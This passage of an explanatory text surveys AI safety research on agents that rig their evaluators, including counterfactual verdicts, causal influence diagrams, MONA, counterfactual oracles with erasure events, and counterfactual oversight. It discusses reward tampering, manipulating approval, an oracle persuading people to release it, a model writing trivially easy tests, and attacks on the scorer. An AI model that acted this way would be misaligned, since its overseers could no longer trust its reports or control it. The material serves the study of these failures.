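Armstrong and colleagues also describe an arithmetical repair, which adds a correction to the reward function after each action to keep its average the same as under the default policy. This guarantees only that the process is unriggable, and it can produce odd goals. Suppose one action fixes the reward function as *R*, while another selects *R* or *R*′ by a coin flip. If the first action is the default, the repaired reward functions for the two coin outcomes are 3/2 *R* − 1/2 *R*′ and 1/2 *R* + 1/2 *R*′. These average to *R*, but the first rewards the agent for doing badly at *R*′. The counterfactual construction gives *R* in every case.

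### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in the small four-by-three grid where an agent can visit either parent, the money or the stethoscope. They trained the agents by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every attempt. There were 36 situations, since the agent could be in any of twelve squares and its official goal could be "banker", "doctor" or not yet decided. They repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

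A standard agent used the original rule, under which the first parent it visits decides the career. A counterfactual agent used the hypothetical version, with a default policy of walking straight to the mother. The table shows what their optimal policies earn. The third column gives the standard agent's score when judged by the mother's verdict.

| What the parents say | Standard agent, by its own reward | Standard agent, by the mother's verdict | Counterfactual agent |
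|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The standard agent made the mistakes described earlier, taking a needless detour to the mother in the first set-up and avoiding both parents in the second. The counterfactual agent went straight to the money in the first set-up. In the second, it could not escape the verdict by avoiding the mother, and it fetched the stethoscope.

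In the third set-up, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer, and did what he said. Half the time the mother would have said something else, and the trip earned −0.3. The counterfactual agent walked farther to ask the mother. When the parents always agreed, the two learning processes were identical, and both agents asked the father.

The first two results are more telling than the 2.45 in the third set-up. In the first two, the standard agent's mistake does not depend on whose opinion counts. The detour in the first wastes 0.4 points under either career, and both parents would have rejected the agent's choice in the second. In the third, Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the mother was right. If the default policy had been to visit the father, the standard agent would have had nothing to correct. The agents also had accurate probabilities for the parents' answers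 from the start, so the experiments illustrate the theory but do not test how well an agent could estimate a hypothetical verdict from data.

### Diagrams of incentives

The same result also has a causal reading, which makes it easier to see what a designer has to change. A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which circles represent facts about the world, squares represent decisions and diamonds represent rewards. An arrow between two items means that the first can affect the second, and the arrows never form a loop. Arrows into a square specifically show what the agent knows when it decides.

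Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate instrumental control incentives with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results. The lecturer has an instrumental control incentive over attendance if the expected results would differ when the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed to what it would have been online. Attendance is then a means by which the decision affects the results. The formal definition requires such a difference for every optimal policy.

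Students' illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would gain from preventing it. But the decision about the lecture doesn't affect who falls ill, so the lecturer has no instrumental control incentive over illness.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues turn the definition into a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to a reward. The chain is necessary because the agent cannot gain reward through a variable if its decision has no effect on the variable, or if changing the variable has no effect on a reward.

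Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show that whenever the chain exists, some choice of numbers for the diagram creates the incentive. Other choices may not, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another. A diagram can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present or how strong it is.

Everitt and colleagues show how a designer can use the test with the example of a program that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the user's clicks, which determine the reward. Instead of actual clicks, the designer can reward the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. The predicted clicks are a simple hypothetical verdict, and they depend on the model being right about the original user. If the model learned from people whose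 opinions earlier posts had changed, its predictions would include the effect they were meant to exclude. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

### The missing arrow

For an agent whose reward depends on an actual verdict, the important part of the diagram is a single chain:

action → evaluator → actual verdict → reward.

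The actual verdict lies between the action and the reward, so the diagram allows an incentive to control it. The evaluator does too.

A hypothetical verdict calls for a twin network, a kind of diagram that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. It contains two copies of the world, one in which the agent acts as it chooses and another in which it follows the default policy. Its main chains are:

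- action → actual world → reward;
- action → evaluator → actual verdict;
- default policy → hypothetical evaluator → hypothetical verdict → reward;
- background facts → both copies of the world.

The agent can still change the actual verdict, but it gains nothing by doing so because that verdict no longer has an arrow to the reward. The hypothetical verdict does have one, so the agent would gain from a different hypothetical verdict, but it can't bring one about because no chain of arrows leads there from its action. The test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive over either verdict.

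In the causal models behind these diagrams, all randomness comes from the background facts, which both worlds share. An evaluator who is strict in one world is therefore strict in the other, and a coin lands the same way in both unless the agent's behaviour affects the toss. This solves the problem with the chess agent, whose coin has to land the same way in both worlds.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes a causal influence diagram of a system that answers questions. If the system predicts share prices and people trade on its predictions, a forecast that a company's shares will be worthless could ruin the company and so turn out to be right. The answer affects the actual world, which then affects the system's score. If the score depends instead on what would have happened had nobody read the answer, the system can't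 improve its score by changing the actual world, so it has no incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Scoring actual states by a hypothetical reward function

An agent that acts many times while people revise its goal needs a fuller version of the diagram. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose reward depends on two things: the states of the world that it actually brings about, and the reward function that people would have given it under the default policy. If *S*_t is the actual state at time *t* and *R̃*_t is the hypothetical reward function at that time, the agent maximises the expected value of

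*R̃*₁(*S*₁) + *R̃*₂(*S*₂) + … + *R̃*_m(*S*_m).

To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states the plan would lead to and infers the background facts from everything it has observed or expects to observe. It then simulates how people would have updated the reward function under the default policy, and scores the predicted states with the resulting reward function. It repeats this many times, averages the scores, and carries out the plan with the highest average.

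Everitt and colleagues illustrate the agent in a grid where it can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits them. The grid also has two squares that switch the values of rocks and diamonds when the agent steps on them. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives makes both objects valuable and collects both.

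The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the user would have set the reward function to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Stepping on the special squares would change the actual reward function, but the agent's score does not depend on that function.

This result relies on three assumptions.

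- The actual reward function does not affect the world directly. This would fail if other people could inspect it, because the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something useful from the user's reaction.
- The reward depends only on the state of the world, and not on which reward function is in force. A function that paid extra for its own survival would break this assumption.

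Everitt and colleagues show that under these assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal concerning the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. A chain of arrows leads from the actual reward function to the agent's reward, but it passes through the agent's later actions. The agent observes what people have told it to do, learns something about what they would have told it under the default policy, and acts on that.

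### Why the agent still has reason to learn

The agent therefore has an incentive to learn the verdict, but is indifferent to what the verdict is. In the gridworld, learning the mother's opinion justified a long walk, and the wristband robot would check IDs if doing so were easy enough. Without this incentive, the agent would be useless in most situations, because it would act on its initial guess and never consult anyone.

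A bribed evaluator's approval contains no information about what the evaluator would have said without the bribe, so an agent that still needs this information has reason to leave the evaluator's judgement alone. Once the agent has learned enough, it neither gains nor loses by changing the actual verdict, and it may change it as a side effect of something else.

Wanting information can also lead to harm. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may speed up its learning through forceful interrogation or other undesirable means. If reading someone's private letters would settle what they would have said, the agent has a reason to read them, because the proof includes no penalty for the loss of privacy.

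Uncertainty about which reward function people would have chosen also has a benefit. The agent has to plan for several possibilities, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that this may make it more careful about side effects, since an irreversible action could score badly under a reward function it has not ruled out.

### What the proof requires

According to the theorem, no policy changes the expected value of the hypothetical verdict. The proof depends on the assumptions that the agent knows and uses the true model of the world and that the default policy is fixed.

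Armstrong and O'Rourke add that if the agent's model differs from the truth, the designer should calculate the hypothetical verdict with the agent's model, not the true one. The proof relies on the fact that an agent cannot expect its own confidence to rise or fall. It can, however, expect a change in an estimate made with a different model. Suppose a separate program estimates whether a customer would have had a wristband, and the program treats any actual wristband as strong evidence of adulthood. The robot can foresee that giving out a wristband will raise the estimate, so it gives one to everybody. The agent in the heroin example had the same fault.

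An agent with a single consistent model is therefore indifferent to manipulating the actual verdict, even if the model is wrong. The model still needs to be accurate, because an agent that is mistaken about how people reach their verdicts will pursue a goal they would not have set.

The agent can learn how people reach their verdicts by observing them, but Everitt and colleagues say this requires the process that produces verdicts to be stable and to work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. The further the default policy takes the evaluator from any situation in the agent's data, the less the agent can rely on this being true. The agent also has to simulate a second world for every plan it considers, which can take a lot of computation.

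The default policy has to be fixed because step 1 of the calculation uses it to determine *c*(*s*). If a designer instead defines the default as whatever the agent usually does, and updates it every month, the agent's conduct this month affects next month's hypothetical verdict, so the agent can rig that verdict again.

### How the default policy shapes the goal

The proof holds for any fixed default policy, including a foolish one, so whether the hypothetical verdict is worth obeying depends entirely on which policy the designer chooses.

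In the first gridworld set-up, where the mother says "banker" and the father "doctor", a default of visiting the father would make medicine the goal. The counterfactual agent would fetch the stethoscope for 0.9 points instead of the money for 9.9. A default of going straight to the money would be worse, because the agent asks neither parent under that policy and the official goal remains an even mixture of the two careers whatever the parents think. The agent's learning process would be uninfluenceable, but it would still take the money even when both parents would have said "doctor", as the faulty standard agent did.

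Similarly, if the default policy in the rocks-and-diamonds grid were to stay away from the user, the hypothetical user would never correct the reward function, and the agent would collect rocks. The agent would also collect rocks if the default were to threaten the user until they approved of rocks. It would have no incentive to threaten anyone in the actual world, because the hypothetical user would already have been threatened into approving.

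Everitt and colleagues recommend a safe default policy that influences the verdict as little as possible, so that the result indicates what an unmanipulated user wants. The examples show that this is not quite enough, because staying away from the user has very little influence but also keeps the user from noticing the mistake. A good default lets the evaluator learn what the verdict depends on and leaves their judgement free. These aims can conflict. If the default is that nobody switches the agent on, the agent cannot manipulate anyone in the hypothetical world, but the evaluator never sees its proposals and so cannot approve or reject them.

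### From the diagram to a trained system

The path test applies to the goal in the diagram, but a designer still has to build an agent with that goal. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, meaning that it identifies what an agent has an incentive to do in a given causal graph. Leaving an arrow out of the diagram doesn't remove the incentive if the training process contains that causal link.

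*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence of this. Its method trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, chains of arrows run from each action through all later states and rewards. MONA removes the later rewards from the objective, so, by the path test, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states.

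In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Training with MONA did not, and the resulting code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA was meant to stop the outcomes of an agent's actions from affecting its reward. When Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer's approval depend on those outcomes, the agent could again learn to exploit the reward.

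MONA removes the agent's incentive to act now to influence later verdicts. But because it uses an actual verdict, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, for example by making a human rater expect good results from an action. A hypothetical verdict removes the incentive to manipulate approval at any time, provided that the agent really pursues the hypothetical verdict rather than an actual one.

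A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether training can ensure this. It concerns systems that answer questions about things their developers cannot observe. For instance, a weather program might report whether the sun was shining when the developers have only measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers want it to report its own best estimate. But a program that predicts which answer the developers would accept gives the same answers as an honest one wherever their feedback is correct. Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest program, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training.

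Their theorem concerns honest answers, but the same difficulty applies to hypothetical verdicts, which developers also cannot observe. In any training case where the actual and hypothetical verdicts agree, an agent that pursues one gets the same reward as an agent that pursues the other. The two agents differ only when manipulation becomes possible. To tell them apart, developers need feedback about the hypothetical verdict. They can estimate it using a model of a person, which may contain errors, or they can occasionally arrange for the stated conditions to hold and ask a real evaluator.

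## Consulting a real evaluator on rare, random occasions

One can flip a biased coin and consult a real evaluator only if it lands heads. The agent's goal then refers to what the evaluator would say if the coin landed heads. Most verdicts remain hypothetical, but each consultation produces a real one to compare with the agent's prediction.

### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano proposed this for systems that make more decisions than people can review, such as those trading assets or operating heavy machinery. His post *Human in counterfactual loop*, hosted on Arbital, describes what the system does each time it needs human feedback.

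1. It flips a coin that lands heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
2. If the coin lands heads, it gives a person the relevant context and asks for feedback, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. However the coin lands, it predicts the feedback that the person would eventually give after heads, and uses the prediction as if a person had given it.

At these odds, a system that makes a million decisions a day consults a person about ten times a day. The person can therefore take an hour over a decision that the system made in a fraction of a second. Christiano adds that a group, or even a whole democracy, could take the person's place.

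The coin also simplifies the prediction. An agent that imagines a world in which it followed a default policy has to work out how that world would differ from its own. If the agent cannot tell how the coin will land, the decisions that follow heads are a random sample of all its decisions, and the hypothetical verdict is an ordinary conditional prediction:

*P*(verdict | context, heads).

Christiano would not reduce the probability of heads to zero, because the predictor may need examples of real feedback and the evaluator needs practice. Neither requires many consultations per machine, since one person could oversee thousands of machines in a warehouse and review a few decisions a day. The quality of the predictions depends on the system's capability. The scheme also doesn't stop a system that has some other reason to exclude people.

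Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's posts, compares the scheme with ordinary machine learning. Developers usually train a system on labelled examples before deploying it, and those examples may not resemble the cases it meets later. Under counterfactual oversight, people instead label a random subset of the decisions the system makes in use, chosen after it has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions they will label, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest. A system that behaves well on the labelled cases must therefore behave well on the others.

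This guarantee is about average behaviour. If one in a million of a system's decisions is disastrous and people review one decision in 100,000, they can expect to see one disaster in every hundred billion decisions. The review may also come after the damage.

### Verdicts that arrive after the agent has acted

Delayed feedback saves time, but it can restore the agent's influence over the verdict. In Christiano's procedure, the system acts on its prediction even when the coin lands heads, so the person may see the results before judging the decision. The predicted verdict then depends on what the agent does.

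Suppose a trading system asks whether it should sell a large shareholding. If it sells, the sale pushes the price down, and a week later the person concludes that selling was wise. If it keeps the shares, the price holds, and the person concludes that keeping them was wise. Whichever verdict the system predicts, it acts on the prediction and so makes it true. The coin doesn't prevent this, because the system does the same thing after heads as after tails. The system can therefore rig the verdict, just as the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

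To prevent this, Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, proposes keeping the system's output in a protected store until the label exists, though the person who produces the label may see the question. For the trading system, the designer could record the facts available at the time of the decision and ask for a verdict based only on those. The evaluator would then judge without hindsight, which may be a serious loss if the consequences are hard to foresee.

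### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply random consultation to an oracle, a system that can only answer questions. They assume the worst about its abilities, namely that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises an ordinary reward would give that answer.

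Their remedy is an erasure event *E*, a rare random event in which nobody sees the answer.

- If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the designers shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
- If there is an erasure, an automatic system stores the answer, waits until the true value is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Let *F* be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months' time, and let *o* be the oracle's answer. With *I*_E equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

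*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*).

Here *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* gives such a rule:

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) · *g*′(*o*).

To see why, let *m* be the expected value of *F*. The expected score is *g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*) · *g*′(*o*), which is the height at *m* of the tangent to *g* at *o*. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, so the expected score is highest when *o* = *m*. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the rule favours the same answers as a penalty for squared error, −(*F* − *o*)².

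Writing 𝔼 for expected value, the oracle's expected reward is

𝔼(*R*) = *P*(*E*) · 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*).

The answer has no effect on *P*(*E*), so the oracle can increase its reward only through the score it gets after an erasure. Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so it cannot affect *F*, and 𝔼(*F* | *E*, *o*) = 𝔼(*F* | *E*) for every *o*. By the property of the scoring rule, the best answer is therefore 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the answer. A message that persuades people to release the oracle gets no reward if they read it and a poor score if it is erased.

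*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* explains the design with two diagrams. In one, people read the answer, and no arrow leads to the reward because the reward is always 0. In the other, the reward depends on the state of the world, but no arrow leads from the answer to that state. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so. A twin network represents the same goal without the coin flip.

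The quantity *F* could be the score an evaluator will give a plan, in which case the oracle predicts a hypothetical verdict. But someone has to obtain the true value after each erasure, because the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the erased ones. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, asking whether a medical treatment will work produces useful answers only if people test the treatment when an erasure occurs.

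### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. If people see it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

0.7 × (the profit without a prediction) + 0.6 × (the prediction).

A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle publishes a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased predictions. Its mean squared error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not.

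Under the profit rule, once the network has learned the unpublished profits exactly, each published prediction is still too low by 30% of its own value. Averaged over the 26 companies, the squared error is about 19, a typical miss of 4.4 on profits that range from 0 to 25. For the company that would have made 6 with no published prediction, the oracle answers 6, but the prediction that comes true when people see it is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

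The experiment shows that a simple network can learn the hypothetical quantity from erasures alone, and that its answer can be badly wrong when people do read it. It does not test resistance to manipulation, because the network could not plan an escape.

### Acting as if an event were impossible

The counterfactual oracle is an instance of a general theorem in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on indifference methods. Let *Z* be an unriggable event and *c* any constant. An agent whose reward is *c* when *Z* happens and *R* otherwise behaves like an agent that maximises *R* and is certain that *Z* will never happen.

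Suppose one gambler is certain that a coin will land tails. Another knows that the coin is fair but will end up with the same fixed sum if it lands heads, whatever they bet. Both will bet on tails at any odds, since the second gambler loses nothing if the bet fails.

The proof takes one line. Under a policy π, the agent's expected reward is

*P*(*Z*) · *c* + (1 − *P*(*Z*)) · 𝔼(*R* | not *Z*, π).

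Because *Z* is unriggable, π affects only the last factor, which is exactly what an agent that disbelieved in *Z* would maximise. For the oracle, *Z* is "people read the answer" and *c* is 0, so it answers as if nobody would read what it writes, although its beliefs about its readers remain accurate.

The same method works on the wristband robot. Let *Z* be "no human checks this customer". The method multiplies all the robot's rewards by zero when *Z* happens, so only checked customers count, and a checked customer has a wristband only if they are an adult. The table gives the average reward per checked customer, assuming the robot then serves everyone with a wristband.

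| Choice at the entrance | Customer looks adult | Customer looks under age |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | ⅓ | −⅓ |
| Refuse one | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for ID | −⅓ | −⅔ |

The robot judges customers by their appearance and no longer gains anything by giving everybody a wristband. The 1% of customers whom a human checks determine how it treats the other 99%.

### The causal counterfactual

Under the policy counterfactual, the robot serves drinks according to its own estimate of a customer's age, regardless of what the customer is wearing on their wrist. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this is unsuitable if people want the actual verdict to control the agent. Their causal counterfactual lets the actual verdict control the agent while still giving the agent no reason to rig it.

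For the robot, the method replaces "has a wristband" and "has no wristband" with two events that the robot cannot influence:

- *A*: a human checked the customer, who is an adult;
- *M*: a human checked the customer, who is a minor.

The robot incurs the usual fines at the entrance. At the bar, serving a drink earns a point if *A* happened, loses a point if *M* happened, and otherwise earns nothing.

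Suppose a customer arrives at the bar with a wristband. *M* is impossible, because a human check would have removed a minor's wristband. *A* is still possible, so serving can only increase the robot's reward. If the customer looked adult and the robot gave them the wristband without being corrected, the probability of *A* is 2/299. The expected gain is less than a hundredth of a point, but that still makes serving the better choice. If the customer has no wristband, *A* is impossible and *M* may have happened, so the robot refuses. The robot's choice therefore depends on the actual wristband, although the definition of the reward for drinks doesn't refer to it.

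Giving or refusing a wristband at the entrance doesn't change how many points the robot can expect at the bar. A customer who looks adult brings in an expected 1/150 of a point there either way, because the robot's choice affects neither the customer's age nor the chance of a check. The choice affects only the fines, which are lower on average if the robot goes by appearance.

The general definition requires both replacement events to be unriggable. The probability of each event must never exceed the lowest probability that any policy could give to the verdict it replaces, so ruling out a verdict also rules out its replacement. Each event must also be independent of the reward attached to it, and at least one of the two must always remain possible. The last condition fails if the robot learns that no human checked a customer. Serving and refusing then both earn nothing, and the wristband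 no longer controls the robot.

### An unpredictable coin

The oracle has a similar weakness. If it knows there will be no erasure, it knows every answer will earn 0. It then has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but also none to answer accurately or to avoid a harmful message.

Partial information does less damage. If a clue lowers the oracle's estimate of the chance of erasure from 1% to 0.01%, the best answer is still 𝔼(*F* | *E*), because the probability only multiplies the expected score. But the incentive to give that answer is a hundred times weaker, so a slight flaw in training that favours another answer could outweigh it.

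An oracle that can influence the coin has an incentive to do so, and the direction depends on the scoring rule. If the oracle is penalized for squared error, it can never score above 0 when an erasure happens, so it gains by preventing erasures. If it instead gets 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, an oracle that is usually right gains by causing erasures.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a related scheme for a predictive model. People commit to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator produces a particular number, and then ask the model to predict a world in which that number came up. A deceptive agent could not manipulate a truly random number. But the model must believe that the number is random, and users cannot guarantee that it will through the observations they give it.

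A designer could avoid using a physical coin. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose erasure events occur only in the world model it uses for planning. The oracle therefore has no real coin to predict or tamper with, but it also can't learn from real erasures.

### Several oracles with separate coins

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first oracle's answer is erased. If the first oracle expects this to happen, its best answer is 𝔼(*F* | *E*₁), where *E*₁ is the erasure of its own answer. That expectation includes the effects of people reading the second oracle's answer. The designer wanted 𝔼(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), the expected value if both answers are erased unread. For the company that would make 6, the second oracle would answer 6, and publishing that answer would raise the profit to 7.8. If erasures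 are rare, the first oracle would therefore answer about 7.8.

Designers of different oracles can cause the same problem unintentionally. A comment on Dai's post describes several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the same market. If they use separate coins, the others' answers remain public when one oracle's answer is erased, so each oracle learns from outcomes the others have influenced.

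Suppose the rule for company profits applies, but there are many oracles and the public responds to their average prediction. They begin by predicting 6, and profits come out at 7.8. They learn to predict 7.8, and profits rise to 8.88. The predictions keep rising towards 10.5, the level at which a prediction leads to profits that match it. No oracle can gain by manipulating anyone, since nobody reads its answer when it earns reward. But together they produce the self-confirming forecast that the design was meant to prevent. If a single coin toss decided whether to erase all their answers at once, they would all learn to predict 6.

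### Trazzi's objections

In an online discussion of the counterfactual oracle, Michaël Trazzi said its biggest assumption is that the oracle cares only about its current reward. A capable oracle would understand that a nearly identical system will probably face a similar question after it shuts down. If it wants its successors to do well, it still has a reason to escape. Other participants replied that the designers choose the reward and can limit it to a single step. Trazzi accepted this for an agent that considers only what its own action causes, but saw no reason shutting the system down would by itself produce such an agent.

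The assumption matters because an oracle that adds up its rewards over many episodes could fill its answers with attempts to make future questions easier. If erasures occur 1% of the time, it loses almost no reward by doing so, and people will read 99 of every 100 attempts.

Trazzi also worried about early training, when the oracle is still trying out answers. If it seldom earns reward, it may hit on a message that persuades people to release it before it has learned anything useful. The reply was that a random string of text has a negligible chance of being such a message, and that nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards one. This seems right for random text, but it is less reassuring for a system that could write persuasively before this training.

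Another objection was that the many zero rewards could interfere with learning. On average, the zeros shrink every answer's score by the same factor, so the answers keep their ranking but the differences between them are harder to detect. A participant suggested skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer, and Trazzi agreed that this would work.

With that change, Trazzi thought, the proposal was little more than training a model and then deploying it.

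### Random training episodes

Dai agrees that the scheme is a form of supervised learning, in which a system learns to match labels. An erasure means that the current episode has become a training episode. Unlike a model that is trained once and then deployed, the system never stops learning, and its training episodes are chosen at random after it has produced its output. It can therefore adjust when the world changes, although it may behave badly while adjusting.

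Continued erasures can also correct a policy that fits old data but predicts the wrong thing. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that several policies can fit a historical data set equally well. One may predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, and another what will actually happen. The two agree on data from before anyone used the oracle. Once people read the predictions, the second policy would answer 10.5 for the company that would make 6 if nobody read the answer. An erasure would then produce a label of 6, and training would correct the policy. This works only if the policy cannot tell which episodes will be erased.

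Commenters on Dai's post disagreed about whether training also produces a system that cares only about the current episode. One imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails and leaves them alone when it succeeds. Each decision to scramble depends on a single episode, but the models that survive longest are those that arrange for their own future success. Christiano replied that most commonly used algorithms converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within each episode. The researcher Evan Hubinger thought that an agent with longer-term goals could still emerge, because such agents may be simpler or easier for training to find. Christiano's point is about what the algorithm rewards, and it does not settle which of several equally high-scoring systems training will produce.

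The scorer raises a similar difficulty. Dai argued that a system could not cheat if a simple program compared its stored output with an independent label. Alex Turner objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which the system's output might affect. Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network, would not optimise for such an attack. Dai then distinguished a model that minimises the true distance between its output and the label from one that minimises the number the machine reports. Training cannot distinguish these models unless an attack occurs. Even a model that minimises the true distance might try to change the label. Dai concluded that a safe model would have to act as if it had no influence over the label even when it did, which is a rather unnatural goal for training to find.

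### Forecasts that people read

Even if all these requirements hold, an answer about a world in which nobody reads it may be wrong for the person who does. Heitzig (2026) raises this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, noting that anyone who has read the answer knows its premise is false. The example of the 26 companies shows how large the error can be.

The objection is weaker when the oracle predicts a verdict, because a designer who wants an uninfluenced judgement needs to know what the evaluator would say without having read the oracle's answer. The objection still matters if the judgement concerns a plan whose success depends on whether people know about the prediction.

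A forecast that takes its own effects into account raises a different problem, because several forecasts may be self-confirming. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Either 10% or 90% would become correct if announced, so an oracle that picks one is making a decision about the founder's future. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of values determined by a fixed rule, which leaves it nothing to choose. For simple questions about probabilities, and under a mild assumption, the set is an interval from the value without a forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would reach. For the company, the equivalent interval would run from 6 to 10.5.

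Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose letting a system predict the effects of its published answers but never training it, within the same run, on how those answers turn out. The outcomes may enter the data for a new run as ordinary observations. If several forecasts would be self-confirming, separate code chooses between them by explicit, auditable criteria. This removes the need for erasures, but it relies on the system's model of how people will react. A counterfactual oracle can instead learn its answers from cases in which nobody saw them.

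## Choosing what the evaluator is asked to judge

An agent can get a verdict that the evaluator should not have given without interfering with the evaluator, because the agent chooses what the evaluator judges. For example, a photographer who picks one picture out of a thousand to enter in a contest may win with a sunset because the jury favors sunsets.

Let *f*(*a*) be the score the evaluator would give action *a* under the stated conditions, and suppose the agent aims to take the action with the highest *f*(*a*). The function *f* depends on what the evaluator knows, how patiently they read and which mistakes they tend to make. The agent can't change any of this, but it chooses *a*.

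### A fixed evaluator and a chosen plan

For an agent that submits plans to a hypothetical evaluator, the causal influence diagram has two main chains:

- plan → hypothetical verdict → reward;
- evaluator's knowledge and habits → hypothetical verdict → reward.

An evaluator who judges the agent's own plan has to see that plan, which restores the arrow from the agent's action to the hypothetical verdict that the twin network left out. This allows an incentive to control the verdict. No arrow leads from the plan to the evaluator's knowledge and habits, so by the path test the agent has no instrumental control incentive over them.

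The agent cannot change the hypothetical evaluator before they read its plan, but it decides what the plan contains, which might include a misleading statistic or a moving story. This deceives no real person, because nobody actually reads the plan, but the agent still carries it out in the real world.

Such a goal still counts as uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does changes *f*. The agent that was certain its reward was how much its teacher smiled also had an uninfluenceable goal.

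The problem is much smaller if the hypothetical verdict selects a goal in advance. An owner choosing between cleaning, cataloguing and gardening may choose badly, but the agent did not write those options. If the owner scores each plan instead, the agent comes up with the plans being judged and can produce as many as it has time for.

Selecting a goal in advance also has a weakness, because any error in the goal affects everything the agent does. If the owner would have written "make the rooms look clean", the agent has reason to sweep the dirt under the rug. A verdict on each plan gives the owner a chance to reject that plan.

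### The best-scoring plan out of a million

A worked example shows how much selection can mislead an unbiased evaluator. Each plan has a true value *V* and an error *X*, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The evaluator scores each plan as *V* + *X*, and the agent picks the highest-scoring of *n* plans.

1. Let *m* be the expected value of the largest of *n* standard normal draws. As *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, no exact general formula exists, but good approximations do. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give (0.2069 · ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴ for *n* up to 100 million. This is within 0.01 of the values used here.
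2. The sum of two independent standard normal variables has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected top score is √2 · *m*.
3. Value and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the score. On average, each therefore supplies half of any given score, which makes both *m*/√2 for the winning plan.

| Plans considered | Expected top score | True value of the winner | Error in the winner's score | True value of the best plan available |
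|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The errors average zero over all the plans, but the highest-scoring plans tend to be overrated, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. An evaluator who knows about it can halve every score, which makes the scores accurate on average. But the ranking doesn't change, so the agent picks the same plan.

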